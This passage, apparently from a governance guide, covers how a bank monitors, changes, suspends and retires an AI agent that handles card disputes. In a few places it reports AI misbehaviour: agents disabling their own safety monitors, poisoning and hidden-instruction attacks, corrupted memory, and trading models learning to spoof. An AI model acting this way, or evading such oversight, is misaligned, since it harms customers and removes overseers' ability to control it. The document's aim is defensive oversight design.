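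People in the process also have roles that don't depend on spotting errors. *Better together* argues that human oversight supports fairness through accountability and empathy as well as by correcting bias. For accountability, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires that an agent's behaviour be traceable to someone who understood and could influence it. At the invented bank, the executive who widened the agent's authority fits this description much better than a specialist with five minutes per file. If the bank blames the specialist for a refusal she had little chance of catching, the person who set her workload escapes responsibility.

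Contestability, a customer's ability to challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it, depends less on reviewers spotting errors themselves. The customer with two hotel rooms can explain that her parents stayed in the other one. A specialist with the time and authority to reopen the case can then compare the bookings and pay the $180, even if they would have missed the error in a queue of 96 refusals. If specialists catch only 10% of the wrongful refusals planted to test them, the bank can still rely on them to hear appeals, but it can't present their approval as protection for customers who don't appeal.

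## Monitoring an agent whose behaviour varies

An appeal can correct a wrongful refusal, but only if the customer objects. The invented bank also has to notice when its dispute agent starts refusing more valid claims or does something it has never done before.

A bank can monitor a credit-scoring model by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones and watching for shifts in the model's inputs. The dispute agent's decisions vary even when nothing is wrong, so the bank has to know how much they normally vary before it can recognise a change. It also has to watch the agent's steps as well as its results, because an agent can pay the usual number of credits while opening files it has no reason to open.

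According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework for examiners suggests that thresholds could take account of a system's expected variability, and that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm.

### What to measure

| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Steps per run | More steps: the agent is repeating failed lookups. Fewer: it is skipping checks |
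| Use of each tool | The merchant directory is offline, or the agent has stopped consulting it |
| Document requests | The agent is asking for papers that customers have already sent |
| Refusals, by merchant | The agent is misreading one merchant's records |
| Referrals to specialists | More referrals: a tool has failed. Fewer: the agent is deciding claims it should pass on |
| Cost per run | The agent is stuck in a loop, or someone is sending it very long documents |
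| Number and size of credits | Fraudsters have found wording that works |
| Blocked actions | Only the action check is preventing a serious error |

Staff can use these changes to decide which runs to read, but none of them proves that the agent has made an error. Refusals may rise because more customers are filing false claims, which the agent may be right to refuse.

Banks can also use credit scoring's tests of incoming data for agents, but these tests can miss changes that matter to an agent. Banks often use the population stability index, which adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over all categories. Many treat a result below 0.1 as stable. If foreign-currency claims rise from 4% to 8% of the total, the index is only 0.03. But if the agent gets 10% of those claims wrong, as in the earlier example, its foreign-currency errors rise from eight to 16 a day.

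### What a run record holds

To find out why a measure changed, staff need the run record, which stores the inputs, steps, tool calls, outputs and approvals of one run in sequence. The table shows what the record could contain for the customer with two hotel rooms, whose valid claim the agent refused.

| Part of the record | In the refused hotel claim |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their source and time | The customer's letter, both bookings, the hotel's reply |
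| Configuration | Exact versions of the base model, instructions and tools |
| Tool calls and results | The lookup of the $180 charge and what it returned |
| Memory | Any stored note about the hotel that the agent read or wrote |
| Stated reason | The hotel has confirmed the stay |
| Action and checks | A refusal, the rules applied and the result of each |
| Human involvement | Nobody reviewed the refusal before it went out |
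| Outside evidence | The bank's ledger, the letter sent, the customer's appeal |

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose logging much of this for every run, but they include only a hash of the input. Nobody can recover a customer's letter from its hash, so the bank has to keep the letter as well. They propose a tamper-evident log that model risk staff can read without going through the business line. They suggest keeping the records for as long as the bank keeps other model risk records, typically seven years. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months for the logs of high-risk systems. Long retention is risky because the records hold card transactions and personal documents that somebody could steal.

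An auditor can also trust some parts of a record more than others. Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation lowest, internal logs above it, and confirmation from an outside party, such as a broker, highest. If the agent writes that it has credited an account but the ledger shows no credit, the auditor should believe the ledger.

### Replaying a run

When an auditor replays the hotel claim, the agent may now approve it. The change could be due to chance, an update to the provider's base model, or a tool returning different data because the hotel has since corrected its records. The auditor can't tell which of these caused the change unless the run record contains the configuration and the original tool results. She can't replay the run at all if the provider has withdrawn the old model version.

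Ren and colleagues report that Khatchadourian, in *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three finance tasks. Leading models repeated their decisions between 50% and 96% of the time. Small models were almost perfectly repeatable, but only 20% to 42% accurate. A bank therefore shouldn't choose a model for its repeatability alone, because an agent that refuses the same valid claim every time is wrong even though it is easy to audit.

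From the record, the auditor can establish that the agent had both booking numbers, that it looked up the charge before refusing, which rules ran, and that no person intervened. The record doesn't show why the agent took the hotel's reply to refer to the wrong room. To investigate that, she can replay the claim 100 times with the original tool results. If the agent refuses in 70 of those runs, the original refusal was not a rare outcome. She can then add the parents' booking number to the hotel's reply and run the claim another 100 times. If the refusals nearly disappear, the ambiguity of the reply probably caused them.

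### What studies of trading agents leave out

Researchers seldom record enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. In November 2026, Ren and colleagues surveyed work on trading agents and asked whether a reviewer could reconstruct one decision from the records. The reviewer would need time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from each order to the intent or authorisation behind it, the model's version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three of these five items. Studies most often recorded the reasoning and inputs. Few recorded who had approved an order or tested whether the agent would place it again.

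Only two of the surveyed studies dealt with audit, incident review or examination by a supervisor. The survey also found very little work on agents' memory and their own records of what they hold. No study injected faults into these and then checked them against a broker's records.

The survey covers research rather than banks' own systems, which may record far more than a researcher needs for a paper. Ren and colleagues call their coding provisional because a single coder classified the studies, often from summaries. The gap still matters to banks because nobody has shown how well a complete record works. Even with logs, finding a fault's origin is hard. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by teams of agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

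### Telling a change from chance

Suppose the bank reviews a random 200 of the agent's 2,000 daily claims, and reviewers normally find errors in 2% of those they check. They expect four errors a day but will often find two or seven. A control chart plots the daily count and triggers an alarm when it passes a limit that chance alone would rarely reach. The count's standard deviation is √(200 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 2. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here is ten errors.

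If the error rate stays at 2%, the count reaches ten on about 0.7% of days, so the bank gets a false alarm roughly every 134 days. If the rate doubles to 4%, the count reaches ten on 28% of days, and the alarm takes an average of 3.6 days (1/0.28) to sound. By then the agent will have made about 140 extra errors, most of them ordinary.

The daily chart starts afresh every morning, so it wastes evidence from several bad days in a row. A cumulative chart keeps a running total instead:

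C today = the larger of 0 and (C yesterday + today's errors − 5)

The bank sounds the alarm when C reaches 8. Suppose reviewers find 6, 7, 8 and 7 errors on four successive days. None of these counts reaches ten, but C rises to 1, 3, 6 and then 8, so the alarm sounds on the fourth day.

| True error rate | Average time to alarm, daily count | Average time to alarm, cumulative chart |
|---|---|---|
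| 2% (no change) | 134 days | about 184 days |
| 3% | 12 days | 8 days |
| 4% | 3.6 days | 3.3 days |

The cumulative chart gives fewer false alarms than the other chart and detects a small, lasting rise in the rate in a third less time. It has little advantage when the rate doubles. If the rate jumped to 8%, both charts would usually raise an alarm on the first day.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but one merchant's outage can cause a dozen errors at once. If such clusters raise the standard deviation from 2 to 3, the daily chart could give a false alarm every two or three weeks. The bank should therefore set its limits from the agent's own past counts. It also has to allow for the number of charts. If it watches twenty unrelated measures and each gives a false alarm every 134 days, staff will investigate a false alarm about once a week.

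The chart tracks only the errors that reviewers find. If they miss a steady share of errors, it can still show a change in the agent's error rate, but the count will also fall if reviewers become careless. At a 2% error rate, the chance of finding no errors in 200 claims is 1.8%, and the chance of two such days in a row is about one in 3,000. Two days without errors should therefore prompt a check of the reviewers before anyone concludes that the agent has improved.

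### Harm too rare for a sample

Some errors are serious enough that the bank needs to know about each one. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 claims a day and sends one customer's data to another in one of every 10,000 cases. This happens every five days on average, but a 10% sample includes such a case only once in fifty days, by which time about ten customers have had their data disclosed. The bank would have to sample for 150 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. A control chart can't help, because the sample contains too few of these cases to plot.

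Every dangerous action therefore needs to be checked. Each night, software can compare every credit in the ledger with its claim and look for a wrong account, an amount above $500 or a second payment. This partly repeats the action check that blocks single payments, but it also shows whether that check has failed. Software can also count the days left on every open claim.

Disclosures are harder to detect. A program can search every outgoing letter for names and account numbers that don't belong to the customer, but it will also flag harmless letters, such as one that names a relative who shares the card. If it flags 0.5% of letters, people have to read ten a day, or about fifty for each real disclosure. That is a reasonable amount of reading to find a disclosure on the day it happens.

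No program can recognise every wrongful refusal, so the bank has to focus its reviewers on refusals, where errors do the most harm. If it reviews 150 of the day's 800 refusals and 50 of its 1,200 credits, it checks 19% of refusals, compared with about 10% if it picked the 200 cases at random. Because refusals are then overrepresented in the sample, the bank has to weight the results by each group's share of all cases. If reviewers find six errors among the refusals (4%) and one among the credits (2%), the estimated overall error rate is 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 2%, or 2.8%. Without weighting, seven errors in 200 would give 3.5%.

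### Correcting a model that grades the agent

The bank can have another language model grade all 2,000 claims, but the share it flags isn't the agent's error rate. The grading model misses some errors and flags some good decisions. If p is the true error rate, s the share of real errors it catches and f the share of good cases it wrongly flags, then

share flagged = s × p + f × (1 − p)

which gives

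p = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If the grading model flags 6% of claims, catches 80% of real errors and wrongly flags 3% of claims without errors, the true error rate is (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or about 3.9%. At 2,000 claims a day, that is about 78 claims with errors. The model flags 120 claims a day, of which only about 62 contain errors, and it misses about 16 more.

The estimate of the agent's error rate depends heavily on f, the share of good cases the model wrongly flags. The bank can learn f only by comparing the model's grades with people's. If specialists have checked 400 good cases and the model wrongly flagged 3% of them, the 95% interval for f runs from about 1.3% to 4.7%. The estimated error rate then runs from 1.7% to 6%, even if s is known exactly, so 400 cases are too few to tell whether the agent meets a 2% limit. With 4,000 cases and the same 3% rate, the range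 narrows to 3.3% to 4.5%.

Such a grader can still detect change well. If the true error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the number of flagged claims rises from about 91 to 122 a day, an increase of more than three standard deviations. A chart of the flags with its limit at 119 would signal the change in less than two days on average, sooner than the human sample would. This works only while s and f stay the same. A new kind of fraud or an update to the grading model can change them, so specialists have to keep checking some of the grades, including those for claims the grader passed.

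They should also check what the grade depends on. In *ReguSim* (2026), Luo and colleagues used language models to look for misconduct by simulated traders. According to Ren and colleagues, the models relied partly on names that revealed each trader's role. Removing those names lowered a detection score that accounts for both missed misconduct and false alarms by 8 to 18 points, and a simple conventional detector did better. A grader of disputes could similarly learn that long letters usually accompany correct refusals, and pass a wrong refusal because its letter is long.

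### Drift in the agent's reasoning

Error rates can also stay steady while an agent's reasons change. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications, but for new reasons that somebody could exploit. Their July 2026 proposal to map agents in a dependency graph also includes monitoring the reasoning text itself.

Their method uses a second model to turn the text from each run into a list of numbers, so that similar reasoning gives similar numbers. For the riskiest agents, the bank averages at least 500 approved test runs to get a reference, g. It then averages the latest 100 live runs to get p and calculates

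D = 1 − cosine of the angle between g and p

D is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction, and it grows as their directions diverge. To choose a limit, the bank repeatedly draws pairs of samples from its test runs, the same sizes as the two being compared, and records how large D gets by chance. The limit for the riskiest agents allows false alarms in 5% of periods. If D exceeds the limit, a person reviews a sample of runs, but if it is more than 1.5 times the limit, the agent is suspended.

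The sample sizes need to match because an average of 100 runs varies more than an average of 250. Narayanan and Nagaraj also calculated a limit by splitting the 500 test runs in half, but it was much too tight and flagged normal agents in the top tier about 90% of the time.

With the corrected limit, their simulation flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the ten that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the method works in real use, because the researchers generated the numbers themselves, without running a language model, and added a large drift to seven agents. The smallest result among those seven was more than three times the limit, so the simulation doesn't show whether the method can detect the small drifts a bank is likely to encounter.

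The method also depends on text that may not describe what caused a decision. Narayanan and Nagaraj accept this and treat a change in the text only as a reason to look closer. An average over 100 runs can hide one dangerous run, and an attacker who knows the reference can imitate it. Live claims also vary in ways that test runs don't. If the bank checked thirty top-tier agents daily at the 5% limit, it would expect one or two false alarms a day. The method is worth trying as an extra signal, but it doesn't justify reducing the sample that people review.

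### Outcomes that arrive late

Some evidence about an agent's refusals, such as complaints, arrives weeks later. Suppose the agent refuses 24,000 claims in March, and about 1% of refusals eventually lead to a complaint. The bank should expect 240 complaints, but perhaps only 72 arrive by the end of the month. Comparing those 72 with February's full 240 would make March look like a great improvement. The bank should instead compare them with the complaints about February's refusals that had arrived by the end of February. If February had 72 complaints at that point and March has 110, the bank has a warning a month before the totals show it.

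Losses can also be a poor guide because an attack can change an agent's decisions without losing the firm money. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026), Na and colleagues attacked teams of trading agents and changed their decisions, but the median loss from a successful attack was zero, as Ren and colleagues report. A firm that investigated only losses would have missed many of the compromised decisions. It would also miss a dispute agent that follows a hidden instruction but happens to reach the right answer.

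Memory can delay the harm further. Suppose the bank lets its agent keep notes about merchants, and a false reply leads it to write "this hotel always honours cancellations". The agent may refuse valid claims weeks later, in runs that never contained the false reply. Ren and colleagues describe tests in which corrupted memory persisted from one session to the next. If each run record lists the notes the agent read, staff can trace the fault to the original reply and find every later decision that relied on the note. Without that list, they would have to reopen every refusal about the hotel.

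### Differences between customers

An average can also hide worse results for one group of customers. Suppose customers with short records file 10% of claims, and the agent's error rate on those claims doubles from 2% to 4%. The overall rate rises only to 2.2%, a change that would take a long time to distinguish from chance on either control chart.

A separate chart for the group helps, but slowly, because only about 20 of the 200 claims reviewed each day come from these customers. Thirty days gives 600 claims, with 12 expected errors at the old rate and 24 at the new one. The standard deviation at the old rate is about 3.4, so the difference is clear after a month, but not after a day or a week. The bank can detect the change sooner by reviewing more of the group's claims and weighting the results. It should also keep repeating the validators' comparison of customer groups across every system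 that uses the fraud score.

### Agents that go wrong together

Suppose a bank has thirty agents on one base model, reviews 200 cases a day from each, and normally finds errors in 2% of them. An update to the model then raises every agent's error rate to 3%. Each agent's daily chart would take 12 days on average to signal, and the two or three that signalled on the first day would look like isolated faults. A chart of the combined counts would signal on the first day, because the bank would find about 180 errors when it expected 120, with a standard deviation of about 11.

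In Nagaraj and Lee's mathematical model, independent errors average out as a firm adds agents, but losses from a fault in the agents' shared base model do not. They conclude that monitoring can't remove this common exposure, and that firms have to depend less on any single model. Their figures are illustrative and don't show how large the exposure is. But a low average error rate across thirty agents doesn't rule out all of them failing on the same day.

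Agents at different firms can also act alike. One measure of herding among investors compares the share who buy a stock with the usual share, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. If fifty trading agents each buy half the time and forty buy the same stock, the gap is 0.80 − 0.50, or 0.30. Chance accounts for about 0.06, leaving 0.24. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this measure to agents in live markets. The experiments they review had mixed results. In one by Federal Reserve economists, agents herded less than people, but in another, models largely copied whatever analyst rating they read.

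No bank can calculate this from its own records. In December 2025, Kurshan and colleagues proposed four layers of supervisory software, some of it built as agents. In the first layer, modules beside each model would monitor it and intervene within milliseconds. The firm would run a second layer that combined the modules' signals to find faults shared by several models. Regulators would run a third, using anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors would run the fourth.

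The support for the design is a worked example about spoofing, in which a trader tries to move the price by placing orders it doesn't intend to execute. In earlier simulations, trading models had learned to spoof without being told to. Researchers reduced the behaviour by training one model against a detector and by penalising another for actions that resembled known spoofing. These results support using detectors in training, but they don't test the four layers, which nobody has built and run together. A bank that buys its base model also usually can't retrain it this way. The proposal doesn't specify what happens when the supervisory agents make mistakes. The firm's layer is the easiest to justify now, because a bank can start with something as simple as the combined chart.

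### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

All these methods fail if the agent can change its own records or switch off an alarm. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). An agent may do this without intending to evade monitoring. For example, it may turn off logging to speed up a slow run.

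The dispute agent's login should therefore not let it edit logs, alarm limits or the monitoring software. The payment system and the other tools should write the records, so that each credit appears in them whether or not the agent reports it. The bank can then compare sources. If the ledger shows 1,200 credits and the run records account for 1,198, someone has to explain the other two. An alarm should also go off when the monitor stops reporting, because the bank could otherwise mistake a broken monitor for a lack of problems.

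The same separation should apply to people. The head of card disputes should see every chart, but someone outside her department should approve any change to the alarm limits. Otherwise, she could silence an embarrassing alarm by raising the limit from ten errors to fifteen.

A monitor that uses a language model needs further limits. Ren and colleagues propose an audit agent that can read the records but not alter them, and runs on a different model family from the agent it examines. Ordinary software would produce the evidence, the audit agent would cite a record for each finding, and a person would check those records before signing. They have not tested the design, but using a different model family is a sensible precaution against both agents making the same mistakes.

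## Changes, suspension and retirement

Many of the faults that monitoring finds begin with a deliberate change, such as an edit to the agent's instructions or a new version of its base model. A bank can test most of these changes before they take effect. When a fault still gets through, the bank must be able to stop the agent, compensate any customers it harmed and decide whether to use the agent again.

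### Which changes need a test or a new approval

The dispute agent may behave differently after a change in its base model, instructions, tools, data, permissions, memory, workload or purpose. If a change can't affect any decision, the invented bank only records who changed what and when. If it can, validators retest the agent. The bank also requires new approval if the change replaces the base model or gives the agent a new job, wider powers or far more work.

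| What changes | Record only | Retest | Retest and new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The provider changes its prices | The provider changes a safety filter | A new version or a different model |
| Instructions | A corrected phone number | A reworded rule on conflicting documents | A new ground for refusing claims |
| Tools | A lookup that runs faster | A merchant directory with new fields | A new tool that can move money |
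| Data | Each day's new claims | A retrained fraud score | A new source, such as customers' phone locations |
| Permissions | Removal of one the agent never used | Removal of one it did use | Any added permission |
| Memory | Notes that expire on schedule | A bulk correction of notes | Letting the agent keep notes for the first time |
| Volume | 2,000 claims a day become 2,200 | A new card doubles foreign-currency claims | 2,000 claims a day become 4,000 |
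| Purpose | None | None | Chargebacks or business cards |

After a retest, the person who approved the agent's current stage only confirms the authority she has already granted. A new approval means accepting a risk she has not considered before, so the agent must first repeat the offline tests and release stages.

Narayanan and Nagaraj are stricter and would revalidate the agent after every edit to its instructions. This protects the bank from edits that look trivial but aren't. But staff may then leave a wrong phone number in place for months because correcting it requires a full round of tests. A safeguard that takes less work is to retest the agent every quarter or after ten recorded edits, since small edits can add up.

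Changes that only restrict the agent can take effect immediately. If fraudsters find wording that produces $500 credits, the bank can lower the limit to $100 within minutes and test afterwards, though specialists would then have to handle every claim above $100. Some changes raise privacy questions that accuracy tests don't cover. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that a bank may revisit privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. A new provider might, for example, store customers' letters in another country.

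In Singapore, MAS's draft guidelines listed change management among the life cycle controls, according to Fintech News Singapore. Digital Policy Alert reports that the requirements for those controls take effect on 7 October 2028.

### When the provider changes the base model

Providers often offer the same base model under two names. An undated name such as gpt-5-mini can point to a new version at any time, whereas gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 refers to one fixed version. A bank that uses the undated name may end up running an agent nobody has tested. It should use the dated name, although providers eventually retire dated versions too.

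OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants. It may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and any model faster if safety or compliance requires it. The version of GPT-5 dated August 2025 will shut down on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice and a life of 16 months. But on 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months' notice. OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule, and a customer complained on its developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

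Three months is too short for the invented bank to put a new base model through every release stage. The two pilots take 45 days each, including the wait for complaints. Together they take up 90 of the 92 days between 14 October and 14 January, not counting offline tests. With six months, the bank could fail once and start again. In the meantime, the old version can keep handling claims outside the pilot.

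Retirement dates can be unclear. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer running the dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the undated name would also stop working. OpenAI's schedule lists both names. A cloud provider may also retire a model before its developer does. The tracking site *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft set 14 October 2026 for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's date. It also reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments from 9 March 2026, three weeks before the old model's retirement. A bank that missed the notice would have had its agent's base model replaced while the agent was in use.

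Providers can also shut down the services around a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its Agent Builder, stored prompts and evaluation tool. A bank that kept its instructions and test results only in those services had to move them to avoid losing them.

### Contract terms and a tested alternative

A notice period in a contract protects the bank better than one on a provider's web page. The bank should ask for a fixed version, at least six months' notice, no automatic upgrades, prompt warning of faults and continued access to the old version for investigations. OpenAI already says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

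Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, add the right to rerun any logged version in a test environment with only one input changed. They acknowledge that contracts don't yet routinely include this right.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires contracts for services that support critical or important functions to set notice periods and allow time to move to another provider. US agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026. Banks would remain liable for what their providers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in place until the agencies finish the new text. They are taking comments until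 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026).

A small bank may not be able to negotiate any of these terms. It can still keep a second base model ready, preferably from another provider, because one provider's outage can stop all its models at once. A second subscription is not enough, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. Validators have to test the alternative with its own instructions and repeat the tests whenever the main agent changes. The bank can't rely on a model that passed two years ago and has not been used since.

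To detect silent changes that contracts don't reveal, such as a new safety filter around the same dated version, the bank can rerun 200 old claims every night, chosen because the agent almost always reaches the same decision on them. If each decision normally has a 0.5% chance of changing, about one will change on an average night, and six or more will change on fewer than one night in 1,500. If an update raises the chance to 5%, six or more will change on over 90% of nights.

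Narayanan and Nagaraj propose that software check the current version with the provider, hourly for the riskiest agents, and suspend the agent as soon as the version changes. This check misses updates that don't change the version name. Immediate suspension is reasonable after an unannounced change if staff can take over the agent's work. When the provider announces a change in advance, the bank should finish its tests before the switch so that it doesn't need to suspend the agent.

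### Comparing two versions on the same 500 claims

The bank can get an early indication of how a new version performs by running it on 500 claims the old version has already handled. Using the same claims removes much of the chance variation that would arise if one version were given harder claims than the other.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 473 | 12 |
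| **Old version wrong** | 5 | 10 |

The old version got 15 claims wrong and the new one 22. The 483 claims with the same result don't show which version is better, so the comparison depends on the 17 that changed. If the versions were equally good, each of those claims would be as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

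p = 2 × [C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)] / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.14

where C(17,k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of 17. Statisticians call this the exact McNemar test. Equally good versions would produce such a split about one time in seven, so the sample can't show that the new version is worse.

The bank should not treat that result as a pass. The new version's error rate is 1.4 percentage points higher in the sample, and an approximate 95% interval for the true difference runs from 0.2 points lower to 3.0 points higher. At 2,000 claims a day, that means between four fewer and 60 more errors daily. The bank should decide in advance how much worse a new version may be. If it allows one percentage point, or 20 extra errors a day, the new version has not passed, because the interval extends well beyond that limit.

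If a test on 1,000 claims produced disagreements in the same proportions, 24 to 10, p would fall to about 0.02. Showing that a new version is acceptable usually takes more evidence than showing that it is worse. If the two versions were equally good and disagreed as often as they do here, the bank would need about 2,700 claims for an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point increase in errors.

Some of the 17 changes are probably chance, because the old version would also change some decisions if run again. Validators can run those 17 claims another 20 times with each version to see which differences persist. They should also read the twelve decisions that became wrong. Refusing a valid claim is a serious error, so if any of the twelve did that, the bank's release rules prevent the new version from advancing, whatever the p-value. If none did, 500 claims without a serious error still show only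 that the rate of serious errors is likely below 0.6%.

### Agents that keep being retrained

Aldridge and Krawciw argue that periodic validation can't work for agents that are continually retrained. They write that traditional model risk management assumes a validated model gives consistent outputs for the same inputs until the next validation. A trading agent that adjusts its own decision rule in response to profits breaks this assumption by design, as does any model that a firm retrains monthly.

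Their fraud simulation illustrates the danger with a model that screens 500 batches of 1,000 transactions. Retraining at batch 300 makes the model rely on a customer characteristic unrelated to fraud. Wrongful declines rise from 11% to 25% in the affected group and fall to 5% among everyone else. The overall decline rate and fraud losses barely change, so alarms on those two measures never go off in the remaining 200 batches. Aldridge and Krawciw's own monitor, which tracks how confident the model is in its wrong decisions, goes off after 13 batches.

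The simulation is better evidence for testing at every retraining than for giving up on validation, because nobody in it validates the retrained model. Among the affected group's roughly 290 legitimate transactions in each batch, wrongful declines would rise from about 32 to 73. Validators would probably have seen this before release if they had compared the two versions by group on past transactions and checked the right group. The proposed monitor has the advantage of working without anyone specifying the group, but it detected a weaker version of the same fault only 83% of the time. It also relies on customers' fraud reports, which take weeks to arrive.

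Aldridge and Krawciw's other evidence bears less directly on the argument. They report that 88% of finance professionals in a LinkedIn poll had no working governance framework for agents, but respondents chose to take part, and the poll measured missing governance rather than failed validation. Of their three real cases, one is an investment fund run by people, and another is an airline chatbot whose error had probably existed since launch. They acknowledge that a drift monitor would have classified the chatbot as stable.

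The argument is strongest for an agent that learns continuously while it works, because it has no fixed version for validators to test. A bank can create a fixed version by letting a copy learn offline and releasing it weekly after tests. The agent then adapts more slowly, which matters in fraud detection, where criminals may change tactics within days. The dispute agent is easier to validate because its base model stays fixed between releases. But the fraud-scoring model it uses may be retrained monthly, and its memory can change every day, so the bank needs to retest the agent after each retraining and review what the agent has stored.

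### Switching the agent off

At the invented bank, the head of card disputes, the shift supervisor, the validators and the security team can each suspend the agent without a second signature. Software also suspends it when a condition in the inventory entry is met, such as a credit above $500. Restarting it requires approval. The bank deliberately makes suspension easier than restarting because an unnecessary one-hour stop delays only about 80 claims, while a late stop can let a fault reach hundreds of customers.

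Cancelling the agent's login may not be enough, because a system that has already admitted the agent may keep accepting its requests until the session expires. The bank therefore cuts off actions before it cuts off access:

1. The payment and letter systems reject all requests from the agent, including payments it already has authorisation for.
2. The intake system stops sending it claims.
3. Security staff cancel the login and open sessions of every running copy.
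4. Staff preserve the run records and the agent's memory as evidence.

Some claims will be half finished when the agent stops.

| State of the claim | Risk | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has only read records | Delay | Start the claim again |
| The agent sent a credit but got no confirmation | A second payment | Check the ledger before paying |
| The agent asked the customer for a document | Nobody reads her reply | Send replies to a staffed queue |
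| A refusal letter is waiting to go out | A wrongful refusal | Hold the letter until a specialist decides |

Claims waiting for documents may be the largest group. If 30% of claims need a document and customers take five days on average to reply, about 3,000 claims are waiting at any time. Staff take over all of them as well as the day's 2,000 new claims.

### A fallback that exists only on paper

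According to the inventory entry, disputes specialists take over if the bank suspends the agent. Approving all of the agent's daily proposals takes 167 staff hours, which requires 21 specialists. If the bank has kept that many, they can in theory cover the whole queue.

But the 167 hours apply only if the agent has already gathered the records and drafted a decision. Without the agent, each claim takes three times as long, and the 21 specialists can clear only 672 a day. After a month, a new claim would wait about 59 days, close to Regulation Z's limit of two billing cycles. If the agent handled debit cards, the bank would have problems much sooner, because Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, generally gives a bank ten business days, or longer if it credits the customer provisionally. After about a week, a new claim would wait ten business days.

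The specialists may also be out of practice. If, after a year of approving proposals, they need twenty minutes to decide a claim from the beginning, they clear 504 a day instead of 672. The bank can measure this by switching the agent off for half a day every quarter and counting the claims staff complete. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that a bank may test suspension, continuity and recovery for its more consequential or autonomous uses.

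If the drill shows a shortfall, the bank can train staff from other departments, keep the second base model ready or give the agent less work. It can also plan to pay the smallest claims without investigation during an outage. If 500 of the daily claims are below $30, this costs at most $15,000 and saves 125 staff hours a day. The bank should apply such a rule only briefly and keep it secret, because fraudsters could otherwise file claims just below the limit.

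### Finding and repaying affected customers

Suppose an update makes the agent misread hotels' replies, and nobody notices for twelve days. The agent refuses about 9,600 claims in that time. The bank can search the run records for refusals that relied on a hotel's reply and find, say, 400. Specialists can decide those claims again in 100 hours, without waiting for customers to complain.

The search will miss customers if the bank has misunderstood the fault, so specialists should also check a random sample of the other 9,200 refusals. If they check 300 and find no wrongful refusals, the rate is probably below 1%, but about 90 more customers could still have been wrongly refused money. Whether to check further depends on the harm, and that many possible wrongful refusals is a good reason to continue.

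Repaying the disputed $180 may not undo the harm. The bank should also refund interest and late fees on that amount, correct anything it reported to a credit bureau, and tell the customer plainly that it made a mistake. If the agent instead paid fraudsters, US banks generally have 30 days from detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. As Aldridge and Krawciw point out, the bank can't tell the subject that the report exists, so it must restrict access to run records that reveal it.

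The root cause has to explain why the model made the mistake. To find it, staff compare when the errors began with the record of changes and rerun affected claims on the old and new versions. In the hotel case, the bank also has to ask why its tests included no customer with two bookings and why monitoring took twelve days to detect the errors. The agent then goes through the release stages again, with the failed claims added to its tests.

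None of Aldridge and Krawciw's three real cases involves a bank's agent harming customers. The most relevant involves Air Canada's chatbot, which in November 2022 told Jake Moffatt, a passenger with a death in the family, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt $812.02. The sum is small, but every customer who asked the same question could have received the same answer, so a firm in that position should search its records for other affected customers.

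### Reporting to supervisors

Under DORA, an EU financial firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The firm must then send an interim report within 72 hours of the notification, and a final report within a month of the interim one. It classifies the incident by criteria such as the customers affected, the length of the disruption, the data lost and the cost.

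DORA's definition fits some agent failures better than others, because an incident has to compromise the security of the firm's systems. If hidden instructions make an agent send customers' data to a stranger, that almost certainly qualifies. If an agent that nobody attacked wrongly refuses customers for twelve days, that may not qualify, even though more customers lose money. The US rule has a similar focus, giving banks 36 hours to report a computer-security incident that materially disrupts their service or is likely to. A bank should therefore also plan to report failures that harm customers without a security breach, and decide in advance who will contact the supervisor, because four hours is too short to work that out during an incident.

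### Retiring an agent

When the bank retires the dispute agent, it cancels the login, passwords and payment authority of every copy, including those in test environments. It also removes the agent from the provider's account and from any e-mail lists. A thief could use an old login that can still post credits, and nobody is monitoring its normal activity any more.

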